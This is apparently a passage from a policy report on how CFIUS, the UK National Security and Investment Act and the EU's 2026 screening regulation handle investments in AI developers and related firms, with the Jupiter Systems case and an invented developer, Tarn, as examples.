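Some companies break their mitigation agreements, and CFIUS often chooses not to fine them. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS wrote that "many instances of noncompliance do not result in a penalty", but it did not count or describe the breaches. Outsiders have to judge the system from a short list of fines, some inspection figures, and a lawsuit. The lawsuit, over a small California company called Jupiter Systems, brought much of the process into open court.

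### How officials check

At least one federal agency monitors each of the 234 agreements and conditions that were active at the end of 2025. For agreements made since 2019, the Treasury has shared this monitoring with at least one other agency. A team inside the Treasury coordinates any enforcement, according to the Treasury Department's *CFIUS Enforcement*.

Monitoring usually begins with a meeting to go over the terms. The company then writes compliance policies, trains its staff and sends regular reports. Officials also hear from the company's security officers and from outside monitors and auditors. Much of what the government knows therefore comes from the company or from people who work closely with it.

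Officials get a more independent view from site visits, where they interview executives and ordinary employees, inspect records and computer systems, and check who can enter a building or log in. The agencies made 40 visits in 2025, down from 79 in 2024. If each visit covered a different agreement, officials checked about a third of the agreements in 2024 and a sixth in 2025.

Kirkland & Ellis attribute the drop in visits to government shutdowns, not to a change of policy. Shutdowns can explain only part of the drop, because visits fell by 49 percent and, according to HSF Kramer, the only shutdown in 2025 lasted from October 1 to November 12, about 12 percent of the year. CFIUS also mentions staff shortages. And 2024 may have been a busy year, since a Treasury official quoted by the trade journal WorldECR (2024) put the number of visits in 2023 at just over 40.

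### The published fines

CFIUS publicly reported only two penalties between 1975 and 2022, according to Ropes & Gray's *CFIUS Flexes Its Enforcement Authority* (2024). Kirkland & Ellis counts five in CFIUS's report for 2024 alone. The details below come from Ropes & Gray, Mayer Brown (2024), White & Case's *CFIUS Announces Enforcement Updates, Including Details on Large Penalty Assessments* and CFIUS's own list.

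| Year | Fine | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1 million | Repeated breaches of a 2016 agreement, including missing security policies and inadequate reports |
| 2019 | $750,000 | Failure to restrict and monitor access to protected data, as a 2018 interim order required |
| 2023 | $990,000 | Two violations of an agreement |
| 2023 | $100,000 | Failure to sell a foreign investor's interest by the agreed deadline (one of two fines for this) |
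| 2024 | $1.25 million | Five material misstatements in a filing, including forged documents and signatures |
| 2024 | $8.5 million | Removal of all the independent directors |
| 2024 | $60 million | T-Mobile: failure to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data, and to report some incidents promptly |

CFIUS also lists an $18 million penalty in a case where the foreign buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary that held the sensitive assets. CFIUS may waive part of the fine once the sale and other corrective steps are complete. The case probably dates from 2024, because Kirkland & Ellis counts five penalties for that year, only three of which are in the table, and found none from 2025 in CFIUS's public materials.

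T-Mobile, a mobile phone company controlled by Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed its agreement in 2018 as part of its merger with the American carrier Sprint, and violated it between August 2020 and June 2021. BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024) reports that the fine was the largest in CFIUS's history and that CFIUS broke with its usual practice by naming the company. T-Mobile replied that technical problems had affected a few information requests from law enforcement, that it had reported the issue itself, and that there had been no data breach. This sounds much milder than CFIUS's finding, but outsiders cannot tell how serious the violations were without seeing the agreement or the evidence.

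### Higher fines and wider powers

A rule that took effect on December 26, 2024 raised the maximum fines CFIUS can impose. Before then, CFIUS could fine at most $250,000 for each false statement in a filing. According to WorldECR, the limit for breaking an agreement or skipping a mandatory filing was $250,000 or the value of the deal, whichever was greater. The deal-value limit allowed CFIUS to fine T-Mobile $60 million under the old rule.

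The new rule replaces $250,000 with $5 million throughout, which makes the most difference for small deals and false statements. When an agreement is broken, CFIUS may now also base the maximum penalty on the value of the offender's interest in the American company, if that is higher than the other figures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Penalties and Stronger Enforcement Authorities on Foreign Investment in U.S.* This could matter a great deal at AI developers, whose share prices have risen so fast. If Tarn's state fund paid $1 billion for a stake now worth $6 billion, its maximum penalty for one violation would rise from $1 billion to $6 billion.

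Mondaq's *Treasury Finalizes Rule Increasing CFIUS Penalties and Expanding Enforcement Powers* (2024) reports that CFIUS also gained more power to compel companies to answer its questions. It can now punish some false statements made outside a formal review, which helps with monitoring because companies make many of their statements about compliance years after the review ends. CFIUS had recently used its subpoena powers for the first time.

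Besides fining the company, CFIUS can respond to a serious breach by reopening a deal it has already cleared, negotiating a penalty-backed plan to fix the breach, requiring the company to file its future deals for up to five years, or asking a court for an injunction. Reopening the deal is probably the most serious threat to a large state fund, which could afford most fines but would not want to lose the investment.

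### When owners dismiss the independent directors

The $8.5 million case involved a board much like the ones the Pentagon requires at contractors with foreign owners. According to Mayer Brown, CFIUS found that the majority shareholders had organized the removal of every independent director. The security director's position became vacant, and the board's government security committee stopped functioning. An owner that keeps its votes under a special security agreement might try the same thing. A proxy agreement makes this much harder, because Americans with security clearances hold the owner's votes. Kirkland & Ellis reports that the 2025 CFIUS report was the first to mention proxy agreements among the conditions CFIUS may use.

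Companies that break a special security agreement or proxy agreement risk losing their facility clearance, which is probably a stronger threat than most fines. But the Pentagon would also lose a supplier, so officials have a reason to let the company fix the problem quietly instead. The public has little way of knowing how often this happens, because the security committee's annual report on breaches goes to DCSA. If DCSA suspended a clearance, the public would probably find out only if the company or one of its investors disclosed it.

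### Jupiter Systems

Jupiter Systems has about 30 employees and makes processors that join many screens into one video wall. Every branch of the American military has bought its products. In February 2020 Suirui, a Beijing video-conferencing company, bought Jupiter for $7.5 million from a subsidiary of the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn. Nobody notified CFIUS. A person familiar with the deal told The Wire China, a business magazine, that Suirui had thought the purchase too small to justify the cost of notifying the committee.

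CFIUS contacted Jupiter in March 2024, four years after the sale. Its first emails bounced because they were addressed to a chief executive who had left. The companies filed a notice that October, and in December officials warned them that someone could tamper with Jupiter's products to reach government data or disable critical systems. The officials also worried about China Mobile, a state-owned company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. China Mobile held 8.9 percent of Suirui and could appoint one of Suirui's directors.

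CFIUS offered to let Suirui keep Jupiter under a mitigation agreement. Suirui would have become a passive owner with limited access to Jupiter's products, data and systems. Jupiter would have had to fill its top jobs with US citizens, accept independent cybersecurity audits and tell the public who owned it. The companies refused these terms and stopped engaging with CFIUS in January 2025. CFIUS began a formal review in April to keep discussing conditions with them, but decided during the review that conditions would no longer be enough. On July 8 President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter within 120 days.

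CFIUS extended the deadline twice, the second time to February 3, 2026. Jupiter talked to at least three Emirati companies without reaching a deal. According to court filings, Suirui rejected an offer of less than $10.5 million from NanoLumens, an American company, but NanoLumens' chief executive recalls only "limited exploratory discussions". A Jupiter manager testified that Suirui did not expect Beijing to approve a sale to an American buyer. Suirui's founder, Shu Cheng, told US officials that he reported every meeting with them to the Chinese authorities. Shu may have been using Beijing as an excuse to delay, or he may have been unable to obey both governments.

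The Justice Department sued on February 9, 2026, asking the court to compel the sale and to place Jupiter under a third party's control until then (*United States of America v. Suirui Group Co., Ltd*, 2026). The law had allowed the government to enforce such orders in court since 1988, but the department described this as the first such suit filed in federal district court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026).

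Both sides agreed that no court could review the President's security finding. The companies argued that CFIUS had violated their right to due process by giving them summaries of its evidence but not the unclassified evidence itself. The department answered that a district court had no power to hear this defense. On May 26 Judge Amir Ali ruled that he could hear it, but that CFIUS had told the companies enough and given them a fair chance to respond.

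The government still had to show that it would suffer irreparable harm without an immediate order. Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) explains that the judge examined the government's evidence rather than accepting the President's finding as sufficient proof. He agreed that Suirui's control was itself a continuing risk, although nobody had proved that Suirui had done anything wrong. Monitoring Suirui or giving it more time would have left it in charge, so he appointed a receiver, Bradley Sharp, to run Jupiter while Suirui kept its shares.

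Accounts conflict on whether Suirui misused its position. Jupiter's former chief executive, Sidney Rittenberg Jr., told The Wire China that Shu had wanted the company's software code and customer data and that he had refused to hand them over. Jupiter's former head of sales said that Suirui got into the whole system after Rittenberg left. A current manager told the court that Suirui had never sought Jupiter's technical data. A CFIUS official, asked by a lawyer whether there had been a breach through Jupiter's products, said she could not answer without discussing classified information.

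The Pentagon's purchases are also inconclusive. The Air Force stopped buying from Jupiter after the President's order, but another part of the Defense Department bought processors from it for a military installation in December 2025 and again in March 2026, while the government was asking the court to act urgently. The buyers may have trusted the controls Jupiter introduced after the order, which included cutting off two people who worked for both companies.

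Suirui and Jupiter appealed, and on June 3 the district court refused to suspend the receivership during the appeal. Two weeks later the receiver warned that Jupiter's cash would run out by mid-July. The money lasted somewhat longer, but The Wire China's *Jupiter Systems Part II* (2026) reported on August 9 that the company was on the verge of bankruptcy. Jupiter had recently had less than $1 million in the bank, and only Suirui had offered to help. The case was still being litigated when Kirkland & Ellis reviewed the annual report that CFIUS had released on August 7. If Jupiter fails, the military will lose a supplier it has relied on for more than twenty years.

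Suirui controlled Jupiter for more than six years, including over ten months after the President told it to sell. The case is good evidence that the government can eventually remove an owner who resists, but it doesn't show that the government can do so quickly. Most of the delay came before CFIUS knew about the deal. An AI developer's owner with access to the model weights would have had plenty of time to copy them.

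### Why are there so few fines?

CFIUS disclosed no fines for 2025, and lawyers disagree about what that means. Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* takes this to mean that CFIUS imposed none, even where it found noncompliance, and suggests that CFIUS may be enforcing the rules more lightly. Pillsbury warns that CFIUS may have imposed fines without disclosing them. CFIUS formally found violations of the mandatory filing rules in two cases that year but did not say whether anyone paid a penalty.

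Companies may mostly keep their agreements because they have security officers on site, they risk fines, and many will need CFIUS's approval again. T-Mobile says it reported its own problem, which fits this explanation.

Officials may also be missing breaches. Most of the published cases involve violations that were hard to hide, such as a missed sale deadline, an inadequate report or an empty board seat. Only the 2019 case and T-Mobile's clearly concern access to data. Companies are unlikely to break easily checked terms so much more often than terms that are hard to check, so some breaches have probably gone undetected. Jupiter is weaker evidence for this, because CFIUS overlooked an unfiled deal rather than a broken agreement.

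CFIUS acknowledges that it works with companies to fix violations and often imposes no fine, which is direct evidence that it settles some cases privately. But those violations could be anything from a late report to a stolen file.

CFIUS could answer much of this question publicly without naming companies. The law already requires it to give Congress a general assessment of compliance. It could add the number of breaches each year, how serious they were, how long they had lasted, how officials learned of them and what happened next. Many serious breaches with few fines would suggest that cases were being settled privately. If companies had reported nearly all the known breaches themselves, that would raise doubts about whether officials could find the rest.

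Random inspections would help to distinguish good compliance from weak detection. Suppose officials inspected 40 of the 234 agreements at random and found serious, unreported breaches in ten. They could then estimate that nearly 60 of the 234 had such breaches. If they found none, as many as about 15 agreements could still have them, at a 95 percent confidence level. These estimates would leave out breaches that an inspector could not find, such as what staff tell an investor in private.

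## How does the United Kingdom screen acquisitions of AI companies?

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, in force since January 2022, requires buyers to get government approval before they take a large stake in a company that does certain kinds of sensitive work. A deal that needs this approval but closes without it is void from the start, whereas a deal that nobody files with CFIUS stays valid until the US government undoes it. The act also lets ministers examine many smaller stakes and sales of technology, and it applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones.

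### Which deals the Act covers

Regulations under the Act list 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI, advanced robotics, computing hardware, data infrastructure and defense. A buyer must notify the government if the company does specified work in one of these areas and the purchase takes the buyer's share of the stock or votes past 25 percent, past 50 percent, or to 75 percent or more. Gaining enough votes in such a company to pass or block any class of company resolution also requires notification.

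Shares and votes count separately, whereas the American rule on foreign governments' stakes is based on votes. If Tarn were a British company doing work on the list, the cloud company, which has 30 percent of Tarn's shares but no votes, would have needed approval to go above 25 percent. The state fund would not have needed approval, because it has only 9 percent of the shares and 3.6 percent of the votes.

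Ministers may still "call in" a deal for full examination if they reasonably suspect a risk to national security. This power extends to stakes below 25 percent that give the buyer material influence over a company's policy, which the CMA thought Microsoft had over OpenAI. The UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), a list it keeps up to date, includes orders on the purchase of 24.5 percent of the telecoms company BT and an Emirati buyer's purchase of 12.93 percent of Paragraf, which makes graphene electronics. A board seat or a veto over dismissals might therefore expose Tarn's fund to a call-in, but a truly passive stake would not.

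The call-in power also covers assets, including software, algorithms and trade secrets, when someone gains the right to use or control them. CFIUS would probably have no jurisdiction over a sale of Tarn's weights alone, whereas British ministers could call in the sale or even a license. Buyers of assets never have to notify the government, but they can do so voluntarily to find out whether it objects. The power also covers companies and assets abroad if they have a sufficient connection to Britain, such as supplying customers there.

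### From notice to final order

The Investment Security Unit, the team of officials that runs the system, first checks that a notice is complete. This took an average of 11 working days for mandatory notices in the year to March 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026). The government then has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. A call-in starts another period of 30 working days, which ministers can extend by 45, and by more if the buyer agrees.

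A final order is the government's binding decision to impose conditions on a deal, block it or unwind it. Ministers must consider the order necessary and proportionate for protecting national security, a term the Act does not define. Final orders came an average of 69 working days after the call-in. With 11 days for acceptance and a full 30 for the first review, the total is 110 working days, or about five months. A CFIUS case that goes through every stage takes about as long.

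If nobody notifies the government of a deal, ministers can call it in for review up to five years after completion, but only within six months of learning about it. The five-year limit does not apply if the deal needed approval. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on acquisitions* exempts deals completed before November 12, 2020. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, so ministers cannot review that purchase, though they could review a new sale if Google sold DeepMind.

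Completing a deal without the required approval is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The government can instead fine a company up to £10 million or 5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The deal is also void until the government validates it. An investor that bought 30 percent of a British Tarn without approval would have paid for shares it did not legally own, and any votes it cast could be challenged. Tarn's other investors and its lenders would also have reasons to insist on approval.

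This may help explain why the government has been so lenient. According to Baker McKenzie, officials identified 42 potential offenses of completing a deal without approval in 2025–26 and imposed no penalties, but made the parties give assurances about future compliance. BCLP's *UK Investment Screening* (2026) reports no prosecutions either and notes that the Netherlands issued its first fine for this kind of breach in 2025.

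### What counts as artificial intelligence?

The definition is in *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), the regulations that describe the 17 areas. AI is technology for programming or training a device or software to do three things in pursuit of a specific objective:

- perceive environments through data;
- interpret data by automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities";
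- make recommendations, predictions or decisions.

To be covered, a company must research AI, or develop or produce goods, software or technology that use AI. Only using such products is not enough. The work must also serve at least one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security.

The list of purposes predates ChatGPT and does not mention general-purpose models, so it fits a model developer like Tarn awkwardly. Tarn plainly researches AI, but if its model only wrote and summarized text, a buyer could argue that none of the three purposes applied. That argument would be much weaker for a leading developer, whose models can recognize objects in photographs and find security flaws in software. Tarn would probably be covered because of particular uses of its model rather than how powerful the model was.

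A firm that licenses Tarn's model and trains nothing itself could also be covered, depending on what its software does. A tool that checks bank payments for signs of fraud arguably identifies events, which is a listed purpose, so a buyer of more than 25 percent of the firm would be wise to notify the government. A tool that drafts letters for real-estate agents also uses AI, but not for a listed purpose.

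On a plain reading, the regulations cover a medical-imaging start-up whose software finds tumors in scans, because it is developing software that uses AI to identify objects. The lack of an obvious military use strengthens the case for leaving such a company alone, but the regulations contain no exception for medicine and no minimum company size.

### How many AI deals does the government examine?

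The government received 1,324 notifications between April 2025 and March 2026, 16 percent more than the year before, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It called in 60 deals, 54 from notifications and six from its own market monitoring. It made nine final orders, of which eight imposed conditions and one blocked a deal.

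AI accounted for 7 percent of call-ins, or about four deals, down from 21 percent, or about twelve deals, the year before. None of the nine final orders concerned the AI category. AI was not among the three areas with the most notifications. Defense came first with 58 percent, and critical suppliers to government came third with about 20 percent, so AI's share was no higher than that.

Baker McKenzie sees such changes as an early sign of the government's priorities and notes that data infrastructure rose from 11 to 30 percent of call-ins. The AI figures are too small to support much of a conclusion. A deal can also count in several areas, so officials worried about an AI company may also have recorded the deal under the company's computers or government contracts.

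Baker McKenzie and Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) gives figures on buyers that show how a law that applies regardless of nationality works in practice.

| Buyers associated with | Share of accepted notifications | Share of call-ins | Final orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 72% | 52% | 5 |
| United States | 28% | 23% | 2 |
| China | 2% | 30% | 3 |

The shares total more than 100 percent because a deal can involve several buyers and a buyer can have links to several countries. For the same reason, the British figures probably include some companies with foreign owners or partners. The blocked deal, for example, involved a planned British joint venture with a Chinese company.

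The Act still differs from CFIUS because it also covers domestic deals. A British company would need approval to buy another that developed AI for cyber security, and ministers could impose conditions without finding any foreign involvement. This makes the Act a possible model for controls aimed at safety, although it applies only to acquisitions.

Chinese buyers nevertheless face far more scrutiny. The percentages imply about 18 call-ins and roughly 25 notifications for Chinese buyers, compared with about 31 call-ins and nearly 900 notifications for British-linked buyers. These figures don't give exact call-in rates, because a few of the call-ins involved deals that nobody had notified.

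The unnotified deals that the government called in also fared badly, with three of the six ending in final orders. Baker McKenzie takes this as a reason to notify early. But officials may pursue an unnotified deal only when it already looks dangerous, in which case notifying would not have prevented a final order.

### Decisions close to AI

The first deal the government blocked under the Act was a license from the University of Manchester for a vision sensor called SCAMP. An ordinary camera sends whole images to a computer for analysis, but the university's *SCAMP Vision Sensor* describes a device with processors built into its pixels, so it can output only the results, such as the location of points of interest. This makes the camera fast and reduces its power use.

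The university agreed to license the technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, which could then have developed, manufactured and sold products based on it, according to the business department's *Publication of notice of final order* (BEIS, 2022). Bray, writing in the South China Morning Post, describes the company as a maker of 3D rendering technology for architectural design, displays and animation. On July 20, 2022, the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, blocked the license because someone could use the technology "to build defence or technological capabilities". He based the decision on the sensor's capabilities rather than the buyer's conduct. The sensor is fast and needs little power, so it would suit drones as well as animation studios.

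The license was an asset deal, so the mandatory notification rules did not apply, but the government received a voluntary notice, according to Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022). Universities were a common source of such cases. The UK government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2024) counts 37 voluntary notices that led to call-ins up to March 2024. Academic research featured in 18 of them, all asset deals that a law covering only company shares would have missed.

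The FTDI case tested whether the government could undo a completed purchase. A company backed by Chinese state-affiliated investors bought 80.2 percent of FTDI, a British chip company, in December 2021, a few weeks before the Act came into force. BCLP recounts that ministers called in the deal in November 2023 and a year later ordered the owner to sell. The owner asked the High Court to overturn the order and lost. On July 1, 2026, the government conditionally approved the sale of the shares to Willow Vision. As with Jupiter Systems, the government prevailed, but the foreign owner held the company for more than four years.

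SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, bought Graphcore, an AI chip designer in Bristol, in 2024. Graphcore's chip design very probably fell under computing hardware, one of the 17 areas, in which case SoftBank needed approval for the purchase to be valid. The government's list of final orders, as updated in April 2026, has no entry for Graphcore. This is consistent with an unconditional clearance, because the government does not have to publish anything about an individual deal unless it makes a final order. Officials most likely reviewed the deal and cleared it, but the list cannot confirm this or show what they considered.

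None of the eight deals the government has blocked centred on an AI company. Slaughter and May's *How does the National Security and Investment Act affect AI* makes this point about the first five. The later three concerned FTDI's chips, dual-use technology held by the materials company Versarien, and TTG, which supplies communications systems to the emergency services.

### A narrower rule for AI and a wider one for data centers

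In July 2025 the government opened a consultation on the 17 areas. For AI, it proposed to leave out companies that use "off the shelf" AI as an internal tool. It also proposed to add companies whose development work creates or improves the capabilities of AI, speeds up computation, or produces systems that are not available to consumers. The new wording would cover a general-purpose developer like Tarn whether or not its model has a listed use.

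The UK government received 25 comments on the AI proposal, according to its March 12, 2026 response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*. Most respondents welcomed the direction, but some thought the draft would still cover routine business. They suggested a threshold based on computing power, an exemption for users of licensed models, and a rule that small technical changes to a system should not count.

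Ministers accepted much of this. They plan to exclude the use of licensed third-party systems, the use of non-consumer AI for routine business, and some of the modification and testing that companies do when they install a system. The AI category would then cover mainly companies that create or modify AI systems themselves. The response does not include a computing threshold.

The firm that drafts letters with Tarn's model would clearly be outside the new rule. The fraud-detection firm would probably be outside too if it used the model as supplied, but training the model further on bank records might count as modifying it. The medical-imaging start-up might gain nothing from the change, because it creates its own system and sells it to hospitals, not consumers. Its best chance of falling outside the rule is that its system might not count as "advanced". The UK government's *Greater certainty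 for British businesses as national security investment rules refined* says the focus will be on firms that develop or modify "advanced AI". In March officials were still working on the precise definition.

The rules may also cover companies that test AI models. Some respondents wanted the clause on testing limited to sensitive work, such as safety and security tests of the most capable models, and the government agreed to reconsider which kinds of testing are directly relevant to national security. If it follows that suggestion, buyers of firms that check models for dangerous abilities would need approval. That seems sensible, because such firms may learn a lot about several developers' unreleased models.

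For data centers, however, the new rules would be broader. The current rules focus on companies that handle data for public authorities. The new ones would cover every data center that a third party operates, along with certain cloud and managed-service providers. Several respondents asked the government to exempt unimportant sites. It refused because a small data center can be critical to someone and because one buyer could acquire many small ones. Mandatory screening would therefore extend to the owners of buildings where an AI developer's weights may be stored.

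The 2021 definition applies until new regulations making these changes are in force. Ministers promised to put the regulations before Parliament in 2026, and BCLP still described the changes as forthcoming on September 8.

### Too broad, too secret, too hard to predict?

Law firms complain that the system catches too many harmless deals. Norton Rose Fulbright's *NSI Act Annual Report 2025-26* links the growing number of notices to delays in starting reviews. According to Goodwin, officials took four working days to accept a mandatory notice in 2022–23 and 11 in 2025–26. The government responds that it cleared 95.6 percent of the notices it reviewed without further action and met the 30-day limit every time.

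Both sides cite the same clearance rate, but it cannot settle the argument, because any screening system that looks for rare dangers will clear nearly everything. The planned reform is better evidence for the critics. The government estimates that the changes it proposed in 2025 could mean anything from 35 more notices a year to 10 fewer (quoted in Taylor Wessing, 2026), which is between a 3 percent increase and a 1 percent reduction on the total of 1,324. The AI category will become easier to understand, but defense notices will continue to arrive in large numbers.

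Goodwin also calls the process a "black box", because the government publishes only final decisions and says little to the parties during a review. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a statement of how ministers expect to use the call-in power, says it gives as much detail as the sensitivity of the subject allows. In the 2025 consultation, 78 percent of online respondents said they understood what makes a call-in or final order more likely, up from 63 percent in 2023. But only 36 people or organizations answered online, and law firms were the largest group. A start-up founder selling a first company may find the system much harder to understand.

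The complaint about unpredictability intensified after Andy Burnham took office as prime minister on July 20, 2026. His government moved the Investment Security Unit from the Cabinet Office to the business department. Goodwin thinks the new government's emphasis on growth and national resilience could mean more enforcement. BCLP sees no sign of a softer approach, although the move could suggest more attention to industrial policy.

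*Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary published in September by the defense think tank RUSI, finds the overall record very stable. The government called in 4.4 percent of the notices it reviewed in 2023–24, 4.5 percent the next year and 4.4 percent the year after. It is harder to predict which technologies a government concerned with sovereignty will decide that Britain must control. RUSI notes growing political concern about dependence on American technology, and buyers from allied countries already face conditions. In 2025, the government made a final order on the American company IonQ's purchase of Oxford Ionics, a quantum-computing firm. An American developer buying a British AI laboratory could predict fairly confidently how long the review would take, but would be much less sure what ministers would ask it to keep in Britain.

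## What will the European Union's screening rules change for AI companies?

Each of the European Union's 27 member states screens foreign investment under its own law and makes its own decisions, so the EU has no equivalent of CFIUS. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) keeps this arrangement but sets minimum screening requirements for every state. The regulation has been in force since July 16, 2026, but most of its rules don't apply until January 17, 2028. From that date, foreign investors will need approval before they take an influential stake in an EU company that develops certain kinds of AI.

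The 2019 regulation that the new rules replace encouraged states to screen investments but did not require it. It also excluded most purchases that foreign owners made through EU subsidiaries. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed this exclusion in the 2023 Xella case, which arose after Hungary blocked a local company with non-EU owners from buying a gravel quarry. The new rules treat a subsidiary as a foreign investor's vehicle if a foreigner controls it, directly or indirectly.

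Making screening compulsory will change less than it would have a few years ago, because every member state now has a screening law. Croatia, Cyprus and Greece adopted theirs in 2025, according to the law firm Gide's *Foreign Investment Control in France and in the European Union*. But from 2028, governments will no longer be free to repeal these laws or weaken them below the common minimum.

### Which AI systems are on the list?

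The minimum list includes military goods, chips, quantum technology, some raw materials, election systems and parts of the financial system. AI is on it too, but only some AI. Approval is mandatory if the company "conducts research in or develops artificial intelligence technologies" used for one of the following:

- general-purpose AI models, or AI systems based on them, "suitable for the development of space or defence application";
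- general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", or AI systems based on them.

Both criteria borrow terms from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI products. A general-purpose model can competently do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The Act classes the most capable of these as models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American export rule that the Commerce Department abandoned in 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below the AI Act's threshold.

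The first criterion is badly drafted, because the words about space and defense could describe the models, the systems built on them, or both. If they described only the systems, every general-purpose model would meet the first criterion, and the second would not need to mention models with systemic risk. Wolters Kluwer reads the words as limiting the models, which is probably right. Even on that reading, a model could easily count as "suitable". One that writes good software or interprets satellite images could help to develop a defense product, even if its developer has no military customers.

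The second criterion is unusual for investment law because it comes from a law about product risks. Foreigners need permission to buy into a developer whose model is powerful enough to fall under the AI Act's strictest duties. As with CFIUS, though, governments can use the regulation only when a foreigner invests.

### Mistral, and companies that build on other people's models

Mistral, a Paris company and the best-known European developer of general-purpose models, would very probably meet both criteria. The French armed forces ministry has agreed to use its models, so an investor could hardly argue that they are unsuitable for defense. Mistral's largest models also very likely took more than 10^25 operations to train.

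Whether an investor needs approval depends on where it comes from and what influence it gets. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML bought about 11 percent of Mistral. The new requirement would not apply to a purchase like that, because ASML is an EU company and no foreigner controls it. An American company that bought the same shares and got board seats might well need approval.

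The regulation sets no minimum percentage stake, though states may add one. It covers investments that give a foreigner "effective participation in the management or control" of the company and excludes purely financial holdings. If Tarn, the invented developer, were French, its state-fund investor could probably hold 9 percent without approval as long as it had no special rights. The cloud company would find it harder to avoid needing approval, even though its 30 percent carries no votes, because Tarn trains its models on the cloud company's computers. The regulation's preamble mentions "leverage resulting from supplier relationships" as a possible source of influence.

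The criteria are harder to apply to companies that use models they did not train. The table gives the most natural reading of the text.

| EU company | Would a foreign buyer need approval because of AI? |
|---|---|
| A bank that gives its staff a ready-made chatbot | No. The bank uses AI but does not research or develop it |
| A firm that builds a letter-writing tool on a model with systemic risk | Probably, because the tool is an AI system based on such a model |
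| A firm that builds the same tool on a small general-purpose model | Only if the tool or the model is suitable for space or defense work |
| A start-up that makes software for training very large models | Probably, even if it has no model of its own |

The second row is odd because the EU text seems to cover a letter-writing tool if the model underneath is powerful enough, while the British rules do not cover it. Small companies increasingly build on the most capable models, so the EU rules could cover many harmless deals. Lawmakers may not have intended this, since the preamble refers to "certain" AI technologies with strategic importance. The Commission has promised guidelines on specific strategic sectors, which could narrow the reading.

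The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before they go on sale. A laboratory with a very powerful unreleased model might therefore seem to fall outside the list, although its training methods could still count as technology used for general-purpose models.

### New ventures built from scratch

The rules do not require approval for greenfield investments, which are ventures that a foreigner starts from scratch. CFIUS generally cannot review these either. A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* describes this as a compromise between the EU institutions, since any member state may still choose to screen such projects. An American developer that opened a laboratory in Paris would therefore need approval only if French law required it.

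### What other governments and the Commission may say

Suppose the state fund asks the French Tarn for a veto over the dismissal of a senior executive and files for approval in Paris. France must tell the Commission and the other 26 governments about the deal because a foreign government controls the investor. France would also have to notify them if the investor were under EU sanctions, or had seriously or repeatedly broken conditions that a member state set on an earlier deal. If nobody asks for more information, the latest dates are as follows.

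| Days after filing | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 | France notifies the other states and the Commission |
| 30 | Other states announce whether they intend to comment |
| 35 | Their comments are due, and the Commission announces whether it intends to give an opinion |
| 45 | The Commission's opinion is due, and France must finish its initial review |

The other states may comment if they think the deal threatens their own security or if they have useful information. The Commission may give an opinion if it sees a threat to more than one state or to an EU program, or if it has relevant information, and it may propose conditions. France normally can't decide until the deadlines for these responses have passed. Questions from other governments extend the deadlines, and EU law sets no deadline for an in-depth investigation.

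France then makes the final decision. It must give the comments and the opinion "due consideration", attend a meeting if the other side wants one, and explain any disagreement to the Commission and the governments concerned, but not to the public, within seven days of its decision taking effect. France would break EU law if it refused to hold the meeting or explain itself, but not if it met these requirements and still approved the veto.

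Deals by private investors require notification in fewer cases. If an American venture fund invested in Tarn, France would have to notify other EU governments if it thought the deal could harm another member state's security. It would also have to notify them if it opened an in-depth investigation and Tarn had a subsidiary in another member state or took part in an EU program such as Horizon Europe, which funds research. Other governments may still comment on a deal they weren't notified of, up to 15 months after it closes. Under the old rules, member states notified 477 investments in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Foreign direct investment screening continues to boost EU economic security* (2025). The new criteria are meant to filter out less risky deals.

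The new rules let the Commission send every member state an opinion on two or more investments that look dangerous only when taken together, for example because the same investor made them. This could affect funds that, like MGX, invest in competing developers. But the power covers only stakes that give the investor some influence, so a fund with passive stakes in several European developers would not be covered.

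### What national law already does

European governments were already screening AI deals before the regulation. France lists AI as a critical technology, and investors from outside Europe generally need approval to pass 25 percent of the votes in a company doing covered research, or 10 percent if the company is publicly traded. Germany requires approval at 20 percent, but only for AI products that could be used for purposes such as automated cyberattacks, surveillance or impersonating people to spread disinformation. A German developer of general-purpose models could dispute whether it is on that list, as its British counterpart can, but this will matter much less from 2028.

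France often attaches conditions to its approvals. Gide reports that the French Treasury received 418 filings in 2025 and issued 323 decisions, including 167 approvals of deals covered by the screening law. It attached conditions to 49 percent of those approvals. Research on critical technologies made up 11 percent of them, which would be about 18 deals, but that category includes much besides AI, and France does not name the companies. Across the EU, 9 percent of formally screened cases ended in conditions and about 1 percent in a prohibition. The French figure may look so much higher partly because other countries count many harmless deals as screened.

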